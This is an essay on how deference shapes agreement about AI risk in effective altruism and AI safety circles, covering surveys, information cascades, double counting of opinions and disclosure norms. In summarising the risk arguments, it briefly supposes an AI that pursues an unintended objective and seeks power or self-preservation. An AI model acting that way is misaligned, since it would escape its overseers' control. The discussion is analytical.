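# Deference to AI risk arguments within a movement: its social and epistemic costs, and the case for shared priorities

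## What it means to defer, and what the movement agrees on

Deference means adopting someone else's view over one's own, or adopting it without taking the time to form one. People defer to doctors and mechanics every day. They now argue about deference within effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI safety field. Many people in these three overlapping groups believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or end human control over the future, partly because people they trust believe it. Some members worry that a consensus formed this way could look well supported even if it were wrong. Others reply that nobody can work out every question alone, and that large joint efforts depend on people agreeing on priorities.

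Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, describes choosing a career partly on trust. In his last year as an undergraduate, he was weighing AI safety research against quantitative finance, a safe path he knew he would enjoy. He accepted the rough case for worry (something smarter than people is frightening) and knew that clever people thought the problem mattered, but he had little idea what work in the field looked like. He kept hearing that he needed an "inside view", a chain of argument he could follow from reasonable starting points to the conclusion without relying on anyone else. This stressed him so much that he almost gave up. He took a year out, did three internships and joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, though he wasn't sure it was the best option. After more than a year of full-time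 research, he still had, by his own account, big holes in his understanding where he was confused or deferring.

Someone in Nanda's position may be deferring on a fact (how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe), a priority (whether preventing one comes before other things a person could do with a career) or a plan (whether to work on interpretability, campaign for regulation or do something else). Nanda separates the question of whether AI safety is a problem at all from the question of which research direction is best.

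A member could adopt an exaggerated probability of doom from others and still end up with a reasonable priority. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, puts the chance of doom at around 10% and thinks that people who say 70 or 80% within our lifetimes are probably just wrong. Yet he doubts that the difference matters much in practice. It makes him somewhat keener on bunkers and other protection against unknown risks, but he still considers AI risk important. A member could also be right about the danger but have adopted a poor plan from others. TsviBT (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, recalls working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and telling people who asked why that it might eventually help someone set an AI's values. He now wishes he had told them that he was doing it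 mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer at the centre of the rationalist community, was doing it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew maths.

### Two kinds of deference

In *Deferring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes kinds of deference by the reason for them. *Epistemic deference* is giving someone else's view more weight than one's own because one thinks they are better placed to know. For example, a visitor to a town might ask a friend who has been there before where to get coffee. *Deference to authority* is going along with someone's view because of a role or an agreement. For example, a guest helping to cook dinner might cut the carrots the way the host wants while still thinking another way is better.

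Epistemic deference comes in degrees. Someone choosing between two jobs might follow their friends' unanimous advice if the jobs seem about equally good, but ignore it if one seems clearly better. Deference can also be a reason to think harder. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person thinks AI risk sounds mad but will look into it because many smart people seem to take it seriously.

In practice, people confuse the two kinds of deference. A boss often knows more about what needs doing, so an employee can slide from following an instruction to believing that it is right. Similarly, a junior person may repeat the views of high-status people to fit in, and can explain this, even to themselves, as respect for better judgement.

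A second pair of terms distinguishes two views a person might report. An *independent impression* is what someone would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, before counting other people's opinions. An *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after counting those opinions too. Suppose a driver hears a rattle and her independent impression is that a panel has come loose. Her mechanic says it's the wheel bearing. Because he knows cars and she doesn't, her all-things-considered view is now that it's probably the bearing, though the rattle may still sound like a loose panel to her. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* calls this remaining pull an "inclination" and claims that such inclinations can make an inquiring group more accurate.

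An independent impression can still use what other people know. If the mechanic rocks the wheel and lets the driver feel the play in it, she can count that because she has now seen the evidence herself. She has to leave out only the fact that he believes it. The distinction is sometimes blurry. When Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed in 2009 that rationalists keep impressions and beliefs separate, the economist Robin Hanson liked the idea but saw a problem, according to the forum entry *Independent impression*. If one person has recently looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers having done so long ago, he found it unclear which of them has an impression and which a belief. Nanda's later views on AI are also hard to classify. He can explain in some detail why a trained system might become dangerous, but he notes that his explanation still relies on claims he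 takes from others, including that human-level AI will arrive at all and that deep learning will produce it.

The distinction matters most when people talk to each other. If the driver tells a neighbour "it's the bearing" without mentioning that the diagnosis came from the mechanic, the neighbour may count one opinion as two.

### The movement and its AI risk arguments

The movement is made up of effective altruists, rationalists and the AI safety field, along with their organisations and funders. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* lists their three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes the risk from AI. The rationalists are an online community that formed around Yudkowsky. He has argued since the 2000s that an AI far more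 intelligent than people might kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists have many members and ideas in common. The AI safety field works on the problem professionally, in technical research or in policy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, though one reader thought the count missed dozens of organisations. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), prominent funders include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype.

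The AI risk arguments are arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Sempere, who is sceptical of the high estimates, gives the general form in three steps: a powerful enough process would be a great danger to humanity; AI, if it keeps improving, will eventually match a human mind and then greatly exceed it; and at that point it would be dangerous. Other versions add a mechanism. In one that Nanda sketches, developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it towards some objective, but the network may end up pursuing a different objective from the one they intended. It could then have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for achieving most other things.

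Members disagree about how widely the movement agrees on AI risk. Philip Trammell, in *Ingroup Deference*, observes that effective altruists are supposed to share only the goal of doing the most good, but in practice also share an unusual range of beliefs, including about the probability that AI will kill everyone. Abi Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, objects to the popular picture of the movement and maintains that many members, including some in AI safety, don't think AI will kill us all. Sempere once met someone at a social event who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%, while his own figure was around 10%. Both could support devoting money and careers to the problem, so more members may well agree that AI risk is a priority than agree on how likely doom is.

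### The trap argument

An *epistemic trap* is a consensus that may be wrong, looks better supported than it is, and is costly for members to question. The argument that the movement has fallen into one runs as follows:

1. Much of the movement's agreement about AI risk is borrowed: members hold the view because other members hold it.
2. Members mistake this borrowed agreement for independent evidence.
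3. Social rewards and selection prevent correction.
4. So if the shared view is wrong, the error will be large and will last.

Plenty of testimony supports the claim about borrowing. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) reports frequent conversations with highly involved effective altruists who still defer on which cause to support and which career to choose, without having looked into either. Such conversations can't establish how common the habit is, and a survey would be needed to find out. If most members had worked through the arguments themselves, the trap argument would fail at this step.

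Borrowing a view does little harm to people who can see that it is borrowed. But when many people in a group defer to one another, TsviBT argues in *Dangers of deference* (2022), the group counts the same evidence several times. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that unless people know who is deferring, they can't tell how many people reached a view independently or how much weight it deserves. TsviBT proposes that people say when they are deferring and to whom, so that critics can examine that person's position. This argument could fail too, if members already do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Savoie's post, thought that effective altruists may not defer more than the law students or graduate students he had known, and that they were much more likely to admit it.

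Sempere provides most of the support for the third premise. He felt pressure in his own circle to treat one blog post as refuting a method that produced lower risk estimates, when he would have preferred to give both some weight. He also quotes a fellow forecaster on selection, the process by which some people join a field and others leave. People whose first reaction is that AI risk can't exceed one in a million will probably work on something else. Few of them will spend years building the case against it, so the arguments on record will mostly support the view that the risk is serious. The forecaster adds that this doesn't make the view false, noting that defenders of evolution, who were right, also compiled long lists of rebuttals to creationists.

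The same caution applies to the trap argument as a whole. Its conclusion is about how the movement would behave if it were mistaken, so a person could accept every step and still believe that the AI risk arguments are correct. The final step also doesn't follow from the first three alone, because an error is large only if money and careers follow the belief, and it lasts only if events don't expose it. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, can at least be checked once their dates pass. A mistaken belief about how a superintelligent system would behave could last until someone builds one.

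### The coordination argument

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Reducing the risk from AI needs projects that only many people together can carry out.
2. Such projects need *shared priorities*, that is, agreement on which problems or projects come first.
3. Deference is the cheapest way to get shared priorities.
4. The movement's priority is sound enough to act on.

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks of AI alone, according to ABC Color. This lends some support to the need for joint action, but they were talking about governments and firms. It doesn't follow that the movement has to act as one body, and a critic could argue that small groups with different ideas would do as much good.

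Cotton-Barratt illustrates the need for shared priorities with a large software project. The staff will never all agree on the main design choices, so somebody has to settle them for everyone to build on the same basis. A research field may need less agreement. Nanda would fund basically every AI safety researcher who has an idea for an agenda, including agendas he personally thinks are worthless. People who all put AI first can disagree about nearly everything below that priority, and they can have different reasons for putting it first.

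One argument for deferring is that working out an answer for oneself takes much longer. TsviBT's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) lists questions a person might need answered, including how feasible safe AI is, what to work on to reduce the risk, whether to get vaccinated and whether flossing is necessary. He advises picking one every month or year, starting the long process of becoming an expert on it, and deferring on the rest for now. Nanda points out that it takes a PhD student several years to form their own view on one narrow area, and he thinks whether AI threatens human existence is a much harder question than most thesis topics.

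But this premise could refer to either kind of deference. Staff can work on an employer's agenda out of deference to authority alone, whatever they privately think of it. The movement as a whole has no employer. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. Agreement on priorities across organisations therefore needs another source, and epistemic deference is an obvious candidate. Cotton-Barratt would rather see members follow authority openly and keep their own opinions. If that can work on a large enough scale, the movement could coordinate without most of the epistemic deference.

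Either argument can fail at any of its premises, but that wouldn't establish the other. Both could also be right, since one concerns what happens if the movement is mistaken and the other what it can achieve if it isn't. They conflict only over whether the priority is sound. A defender who points to the number of thoughtful people who share it is relying on agreement whose independence the trap argument puts in doubt. Better support would have to come from the AI risk arguments themselves, or from people who have checked them independently. But the priority only has to be "sound enough to act on", which is a much lower standard than certainty, and it could meet that standard even if many of the people who hold it have the probability badly wrong.

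## How much of the agreement is borrowed

The trap argument starts from the claim that much of the movement's agreement about AI risk is borrowed. Checking this requires knowing what members agree on and how they came to agree. Surveys show fairly well what members think, but much less well how they came to think it.

### What members agree on

The research organisation Rethink Priorities regularly asks effective altruists to rate causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) covers about 1,850 responses to what appears to be the latest edition. About 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. About 70% rated each cause as a top or near-top priority.

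AI has taken a decade to reach this position. In 2015 global poverty was the clear leader. Hurford and Barnett found in *Have EA priorities changed over time?* that members' support for AI grew between the 2015 and 2017 surveys. By 2019 AI came third in top-priority ratings, a little behind climate change, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. It was joint second on average rating in Moss and Schmiess's *EA Survey 2020*, and by 2022 it was roughly level with global poverty, as Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey*. Members broadly agree that AI matters a great deal, but when Elsey and Moss asked about 600 people in a follow-up how they would divide the movement's resources, the average answer gave AI 23.2%, second to global health and development at 29.7%.

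A rising average doesn't show how people came to hold the view. In the 2019 survey, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question had switched cause since joining, and 54% of the switchers had moved towards the long-term future, the category that includes AI. Those people may have copied their new friends, or they may have heard the AI risk arguments for the first time and found them convincing. Moss and Schmiess add that the average could rise without anybody changing their mind, if supporters of global poverty work dropped out and supporters of longtermist causes joined.

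One survey question does mention deference. In 2022, 23% of respondents agreed that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 46% disagreed. In 2024, Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to disagree. But the question is about experts outside the movement, and someone who disagrees may still defer to people inside it, so these answers don't establish independence.

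### Why they can disagree about the odds

Members agree much less about how likely a catastrophe is. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) range from 5% to 95%. The median is 25%, and the middle half lie between 14% and 50%.

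Part of this spread comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. But the choice of guests probably narrowed the spread, as one reader of the results pointed out. Another reader cited an earlier forecasting tournament, which asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about the narrower risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Among its participants, excluding seven who answered zero, estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

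Such different estimates can still lead to the same priority, as long as they all clear a threshold. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a budget could remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and that the same budget spent on the best alternative would save 20,000 lives. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, AI comes first when

*p* × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 > 20,000,

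which means whenever *p* is above 2.5%. Someone at 5% expects to save 40,000 lives and someone at 95% expects to save 760,000, so both choose AI.

Agreement on the priority is therefore weak evidence that members have copied one another's probabilities, but they may have copied the other numbers in the calculation. Someone who includes future generations will count far more than 8 billion lives at stake and arrive at a much lower threshold. Pedersen and Moss found that people who put the long-term future first, or who are comfortable backing long shots, tend to rate AI higher. Someone who thinks no amount of money could reduce the risk has no reason to put AI first, even if they put that risk at 95%.

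AI experts in general disagree on the more basic question of whether the danger is real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far off to worry about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best humans at scientific and technical research. The experts' beliefs tended to cluster around two views of AI, either as a tool that people can always switch off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

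The experts who were least worried also knew least about the AI risk arguments. Some 63% of the whole sample had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read them. The safety researchers in Field's survey strongly rejected the statement that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics. But there were at most about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They might agree because they had studied the same evidence or learned from the same people, or because people who apply to such a programme are already worried. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so even the figures for academics are rough.

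### Whom people say they follow

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, said whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecasting report called "Bioanchors". Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four, or more. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but left the same people on top.

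Some of these forecasters rely on similar assumptions, so Clarke and McCaffary also counted the answers in clusters. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bioanchors report, another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have been citing a single line of argument. One commenter suspected that some of the people named less often also deferred to people in the main clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the count shows.

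Clarke and McCaffary acknowledged several limits of the survey. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. A ranking also leaves out how much weight people give to each name. And because the line between deferring and having an independent impression is blurry, respondents may have drawn it in different places. The survey is also limited as a test of the trap argument, because it asked whom people deferred to and so can't show how many of them mainly defer. It covered only timelines, and someone could borrow a date from Cotra while working out the danger for themselves.

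The number who named themselves may well be too high. The same commenter suggested that people with an "inside view" had more reason to respond, because it's cool to have one. A reply agreed and added that anonymity might not help, since people also dislike admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. If so, the results show whom people claim to defer to, which may differ from whom they actually defer to.

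The movement's leaders also agree fairly closely on timelines. Half of those at the 2026 summit chose a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. One reader compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers to a similar question ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. Heavy deference would produce this kind of agreement, but so could selection, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers answered more than two years earlier, about a somewhat different milestone.

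For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what the field should do about it and what mistakes it had made. Four said that many people in the movement don't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner was concerned about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Daniel Filan thought newcomers were too quick to look for the community-approved way of getting involved. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. If he is right, a survey that asks people whom they defer to will miss much of the deference.

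Four out of 17 is a minimum, because McLean didn't cover every topic in every interview, and he warns against assuming that the rest disagreed. But the four were giving their impressions of other people, which is weaker evidence than an admission about themselves.

McLean also found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven interviewees accepted, at least to some degree, the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1% chance and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5%. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, and four expected something quite different. But McLean had chosen people partly for their diversity of opinion and had asked them to avoid deferring as far as possible. Their answers are closer to independent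 impressions than to the all-things-considered views that people act on, so one would expect them to differ more. The sample also included nobody from MIRI, because nobody there was available, and everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

### Measuring deference directly

None of these studies measures how much people defer. That would require knowing both a person's independent impression and their all-things-considered view, and a survey that asks people once records only one belief. We can't infer deference from how much people agree, because those who agree may have studied the same evidence separately, and those who disagree may be deferring to different people, such as Cotra and Yudkowsky. The leaders' estimates vary too much for everyone in the movement to be copying the same person, but most people could still be copying one of several leaders.

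The evidence so far supports a modest version of the trap argument's first premise. Some members knowingly defer on timelines, many of them to the same few people, and some experienced researchers think unacknowledged deference is common. It is still unclear whether deference explains most of the agreement that AI is a priority.

The same gap left an argument over the summit survey unresolved. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. A critic objected that the organisers had invited like-minded people and told them to read memos by prominent figures, some of which promoted this very priority, before polling them. One of the people behind the survey replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos became prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Since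 attendees had answered only once, neither side could show how much the memos had changed their answers.

A better study would have participants write down their independent impressions in private, then show them other people's estimates and ask again. Someone who starts at 10%, sees a group median of 25% and moves to 16% has moved 6 of the 15 percentage points towards the group, which gives the group's opinion a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the group, and 1 would mean adopting its view.

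The researchers would also need to randomise what participants see. Some should see nothing, because people often change their answers a little when asked again. Others could see a bare number, the same number with a famous name attached, or an argument with neither. Participants who move towards a bare number are deferring, whereas those who change their answers after reading an argument may just be learning. Field similarly had experts rate the same statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. But one passage was by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, so readers who recognised his name could have been responding to his reputation as much as to his reasoning.

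The hardest part would be getting first answers that other people's opinions haven't already influenced. People who have spent five years in the movement have absorbed its opinions and may not be able to tell which of their reasons are their own. If they then barely changed their answers, they would look independent, even though their first answers reflected years of deference. Researchers could recruit newcomers before their first course or conference and follow them for a few years. They could also ask established members about something new, such as an unpublished experiment, before any prominent person has given an opinion on it.

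## How borrowed opinions multiply an error

The second premise of the trap argument is that members mistake borrowed agreement for independent evidence. A hundred people's agreement about AI is strong evidence if each of them examined the question, but it is worth little more than two people's word if 98 of them copied the other two. An outsider may not be able to tell which happened. Economists have shown that people in a group can end up copying each other like this even when they all reason well.

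### An information cascade, step by step

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a cascade can start.

In a simple version of their model, a group of researchers must choose between two research directions, A and B. Exactly one will work, and at the start each is equally likely. Each researcher privately runs a small test that points to the right direction two times in three. They then choose in turn, seeing the earlier researchers' choices but not their test results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own test.

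Each test is twice as likely to point to the right direction as to the wrong one, so a result for A doubles the odds that A is right, and a result for B halves them.

1. Maya goes first. Her test points to A and she has nothing else to go on, so she chooses A. Everyone can now tell what her test showed.
2. Noah's test also points to A, so he chooses A. A result for B would have cancelled out Maya's, and he would have gone with his own test and chosen B. His choice therefore reveals his result too.
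3. Olga's test points to B. But she can infer two results for A, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of A. She chooses A.
4. Pete sees three people choose A. Olga would have chosen A whatever her test showed, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he copies too. So does everyone after him.

For the first two researchers, the chance that both tests are right is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The chance that both are wrong is 1/9, and the chance that they disagree is 4/9. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two researchers are in the same position as the first two. The group ends up copying the first pair that agrees. That pair is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the group settles on the wrong direction one time in five. It usually settles quickly, since the chance of ten people choosing without starting a cascade is below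 2%.

A researcher working alone would be wrong one time in three, so copying makes Olga and everyone after her more accurate. But if 101 researchers had shared all their test results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in 3,000. In a cascade that starts with Maya and Noah, nobody's choice depends on the other 99 results. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research, explains the loss as an externality, in which each person makes the best choice for themselves without considering how useful their evidence would have been to the people after them.

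Slight overconfidence would make the group wrong less often. In the original model, people whose evidence is evenly balanced flip a coin, which makes their choices harder to interpret, and with these numbers the group is wrong two times in seven. If everyone slightly overrated their own test, people with balanced evidence would follow it instead, and the group would be wrong one time in five.

A little extra respect for Maya has the opposite effect. If everyone knows that her test is slightly more reliable than theirs, Noah and everyone else should copy her even when their own tests disagree. The whole group then depends on one test and is wrong almost one time in three. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which would have limited this kind of influence.

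The group also depends on one test if testing takes any time or effort. Noah can see that no result would give him a better option than copying Maya, so he has no reason to run one himself. This version may be closer to the movement's situation, because forming one's own view of AI risk can take years.

The movement is better placed than these researchers in other ways, because its members publish arguments and probabilities. Someone who gives an exact probability reveals much more about their view than someone who picks A or B. Career choices and donations reveal less, since people with very different estimates can make the same choices.

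The model also doesn't fully support the trap argument, because nobody in it becomes overconfident. Pete knows that the choices he has seen are worth only two test results, so he would still put the odds at 4 to 1 if he saw a hundred more people choose A. After one public test result for B, the next researcher would pay attention to their own test again. An information cascade can therefore explain why a whole group is wrong, but its members would feel sure only if they miscounted the evidence.

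### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years. Both read a report whose evidence multiplies the odds by 4, which takes them to 80%. Bob then hears that Alice is at 80%. If he treats her opinion as new evidence, he multiplies his odds by 4 again, which makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. Carol also starts at 50%, reads the report, and hears from both of them. If she makes the same mistake, she multiplies her odds by 4 for the report, 4 for Alice and 16 for Bob. That makes them 256 to 1, or more than 99%, even though the only evidence any of them has is the one report, which justifies 80%.

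The same mistake would make a cascade look like overwhelming evidence. An observer who saw ten researchers choose A and assumed that each had followed their own test would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. In one model in Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey, everyone assumes that the people before them relied only on private evidence. The group then gives the earliest opinions far too much weight and can become highly confident of something false. In related models, a wrong consensus becomes harder to overturn the longer it lasts, whereas in the 1992 model one new piece of evidence could break the cascade.

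People make this mistake in experiments, though not always. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites research in which participants counted overlapping sources as separate, even in simple settings, but also a study in which many participants responded sensibly when they could see everyone who had gone before them. People also don't always copy as much as the cascade model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of earlier experiments that found participants followed their own evidence more often than they should have.

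Nobody has measured how often members of the movement double count opinions, but one account shows how it could happen. A commenter on a forum post about AI timelines recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted thought so. He tracked down a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. So the dozen opinions may have amounted to little more than one independent opinion. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

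Alice's opinion is still of some use to Bob, since it suggests that he hasn't misread the report. Agranov and her co-authors tested this kind of benefit by having groups of eight people guess, over 20 rounds, whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. In one version, everyone could see every ball drawn. In another, they could also see one another's guesses, which added no information about the urn. When the draws were nearly balanced, participants who saw the guesses picked the colour that was ahead 79% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw only the draws. The guesses probably helped people correct their own mistakes.

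Evidence about AI is much harder to interpret than a tally of coloured balls, so agreement about it may help more. But Alice and Bob may misread the report in the same way, especially if they learned how to think about AI from the same people.

### The effective number of opinions

Opinions usually overlap only in part, so a group of 100 people is worth something between one opinion and 100. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

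effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, or how strongly those errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the effective number is *n*. If everyone makes exactly the same error, *r* is 1 and the group counts as one person.

The formula comes from calculating how far the group's average is likely to be from the truth. If each person's error has variance *s*², the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *s*²/*n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. Dividing *n* by this factor gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

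| People | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.3, the opinions of 100 people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and another 900 people add almost nothing. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however large the group gets. Clemen and Winkler (1985) also concluded, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

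The right value of *r* for opinions about AI risk is unknown. If it were 0.3, the 59 leaders who gave estimates at the 2026 summit would count as about three independent people. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, but that doesn't rule out a strong correlation. An error they all shared would move every answer in the same direction and leave the spread unchanged, so the spread doesn't show how large that error is. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated, which is unlikely in a group where a few people do most of the original research.

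Groups whose members keep watching one another's choices face a similar limit. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) studied a model in which people keep receiving new private evidence and seeing what everyone else chooses. For one common type of evidence, they proved that a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their evidence directly. Agranov and her co-authors found in the laboratory that groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants could see one another's guesses but not the evidence each had drawn.

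The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tracked whether users looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Those who looked relied less on their private knowledge. Their own forecasts were more accurate, but the group's average was less accurate.

People who choose to look may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment. They hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users, collected their "blind" forecasts, then let them see the others and revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average blind forecast beat the average revised one ten times, lost twice and tied once. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Following the crowd*, the group's average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see other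 forecasts, and 57% of the time when they could. The difference was modest but enough for Estimize to switch to blind forecasting in 2015. Da and Huang also found that users gave less weight to their own information after seeing forecasts from influential users, who were no more accurate than anyone else.

### What a borrowed belief leaves out

All these models treat a belief as a number or a choice that one person can copy exactly from another. TsviBT points out in *Dangers of deference* that copying a belief usually leaves out the reasons for it, and that someone without the reasons can't tell which new evidence matters. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by 2040 because she thinks computing power will keep getting cheaper. If prices stop falling, she will know to push her date back, but someone who copied only the date won't know to, and may keep repeating "2040" after she has dropped it.

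People may also copy a belief that the person they trust never held. They often have to guess what someone believes from that person's actions, which can have many causes. Nanda went to work on interpretability although he wasn't sure it was the best option. A student who admired him might assume he was sure, and then tell others that experts consider interpretability the best option. If enough people made the same guess, the movement could come to agree on something nobody ever had evidence for. The effective number of opinions behind that agreement would be zero, although the formula can't produce a value that low.

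TsviBT also thinks that deference makes people less curious, because someone who expects to adopt another person's conclusion has little reason to look for new information. He gives no data on how often these problems occur. His point about missing reasons hardly needs data, though, because a person who has borrowed a conclusion without the reasons for it has to go back to the source to find out whether new evidence affects it.

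### Saying whom one defers to

One remedy is for people to say where their opinions come from. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspects that few people who quote AI timelines have worked them out themselves, and that everything the community knows about timelines might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke suggests that people explain how they got a number like "median 2040" instead of just stating it. They might say that they spent half an hour putting their own figures into someone else's forecasting model, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, TsviBT adds that anyone who changes their probability because of others' opinions should also report the probability they had before.

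This would prevent the double counting between Alice, Bob and Carol. If Alice and Bob both say that their 80% comes entirely from the report, Carol can count the report once and stay at 80%. If Bob has also spoken to a chip engineer, whose evidence doubles his odds to 8 to 1, he can say so. Carol has already read the report, so she adds only the engineer's evidence and reaches 89%.

Even when people report independent impressions, listeners can count the same evidence more than once if they don't know the sources. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol each ignore the others' opinions and truthfully say that a claim is 80% likely. A listener who doesn't know that they all read the same report might treat their estimates as separate evidence, multiply the odds together and reach 98%.

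The remedy works even better in the cascade, where people can follow others' choices and still report their own evidence. Olga can say, "I'm choosing A because Maya and Noah did, but my own test pointed to B." She still makes the choice that is best for her, and Pete now has her result as well as theirs. If all 101 researchers did this, the group would have all the evidence, and its chance of error would fall from one in five to less than one in 3,000.

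But Olga has little to gain from saying this, and she may lose some standing by admitting she copied. TsviBT describes a norm in some communities that anyone who hears an objection must either argue against it or change their mind. People who are deferring can't easily argue against it and may not want to change their minds, so they may pretend they worked out their position themselves. They may also leave out their sources because they want to sound clever. The reader who told the story about Hassabis had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to on timelines, and said they wouldn't tell him.

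TsviBT proposes making it respectable to defer openly and to send critics to the person one trusts. That would make it easier for most people to be honest, but it would leave a few people, some of whom never asked for followers, to defend everyone's opinions. TsviBT accepts that this burden is a problem.

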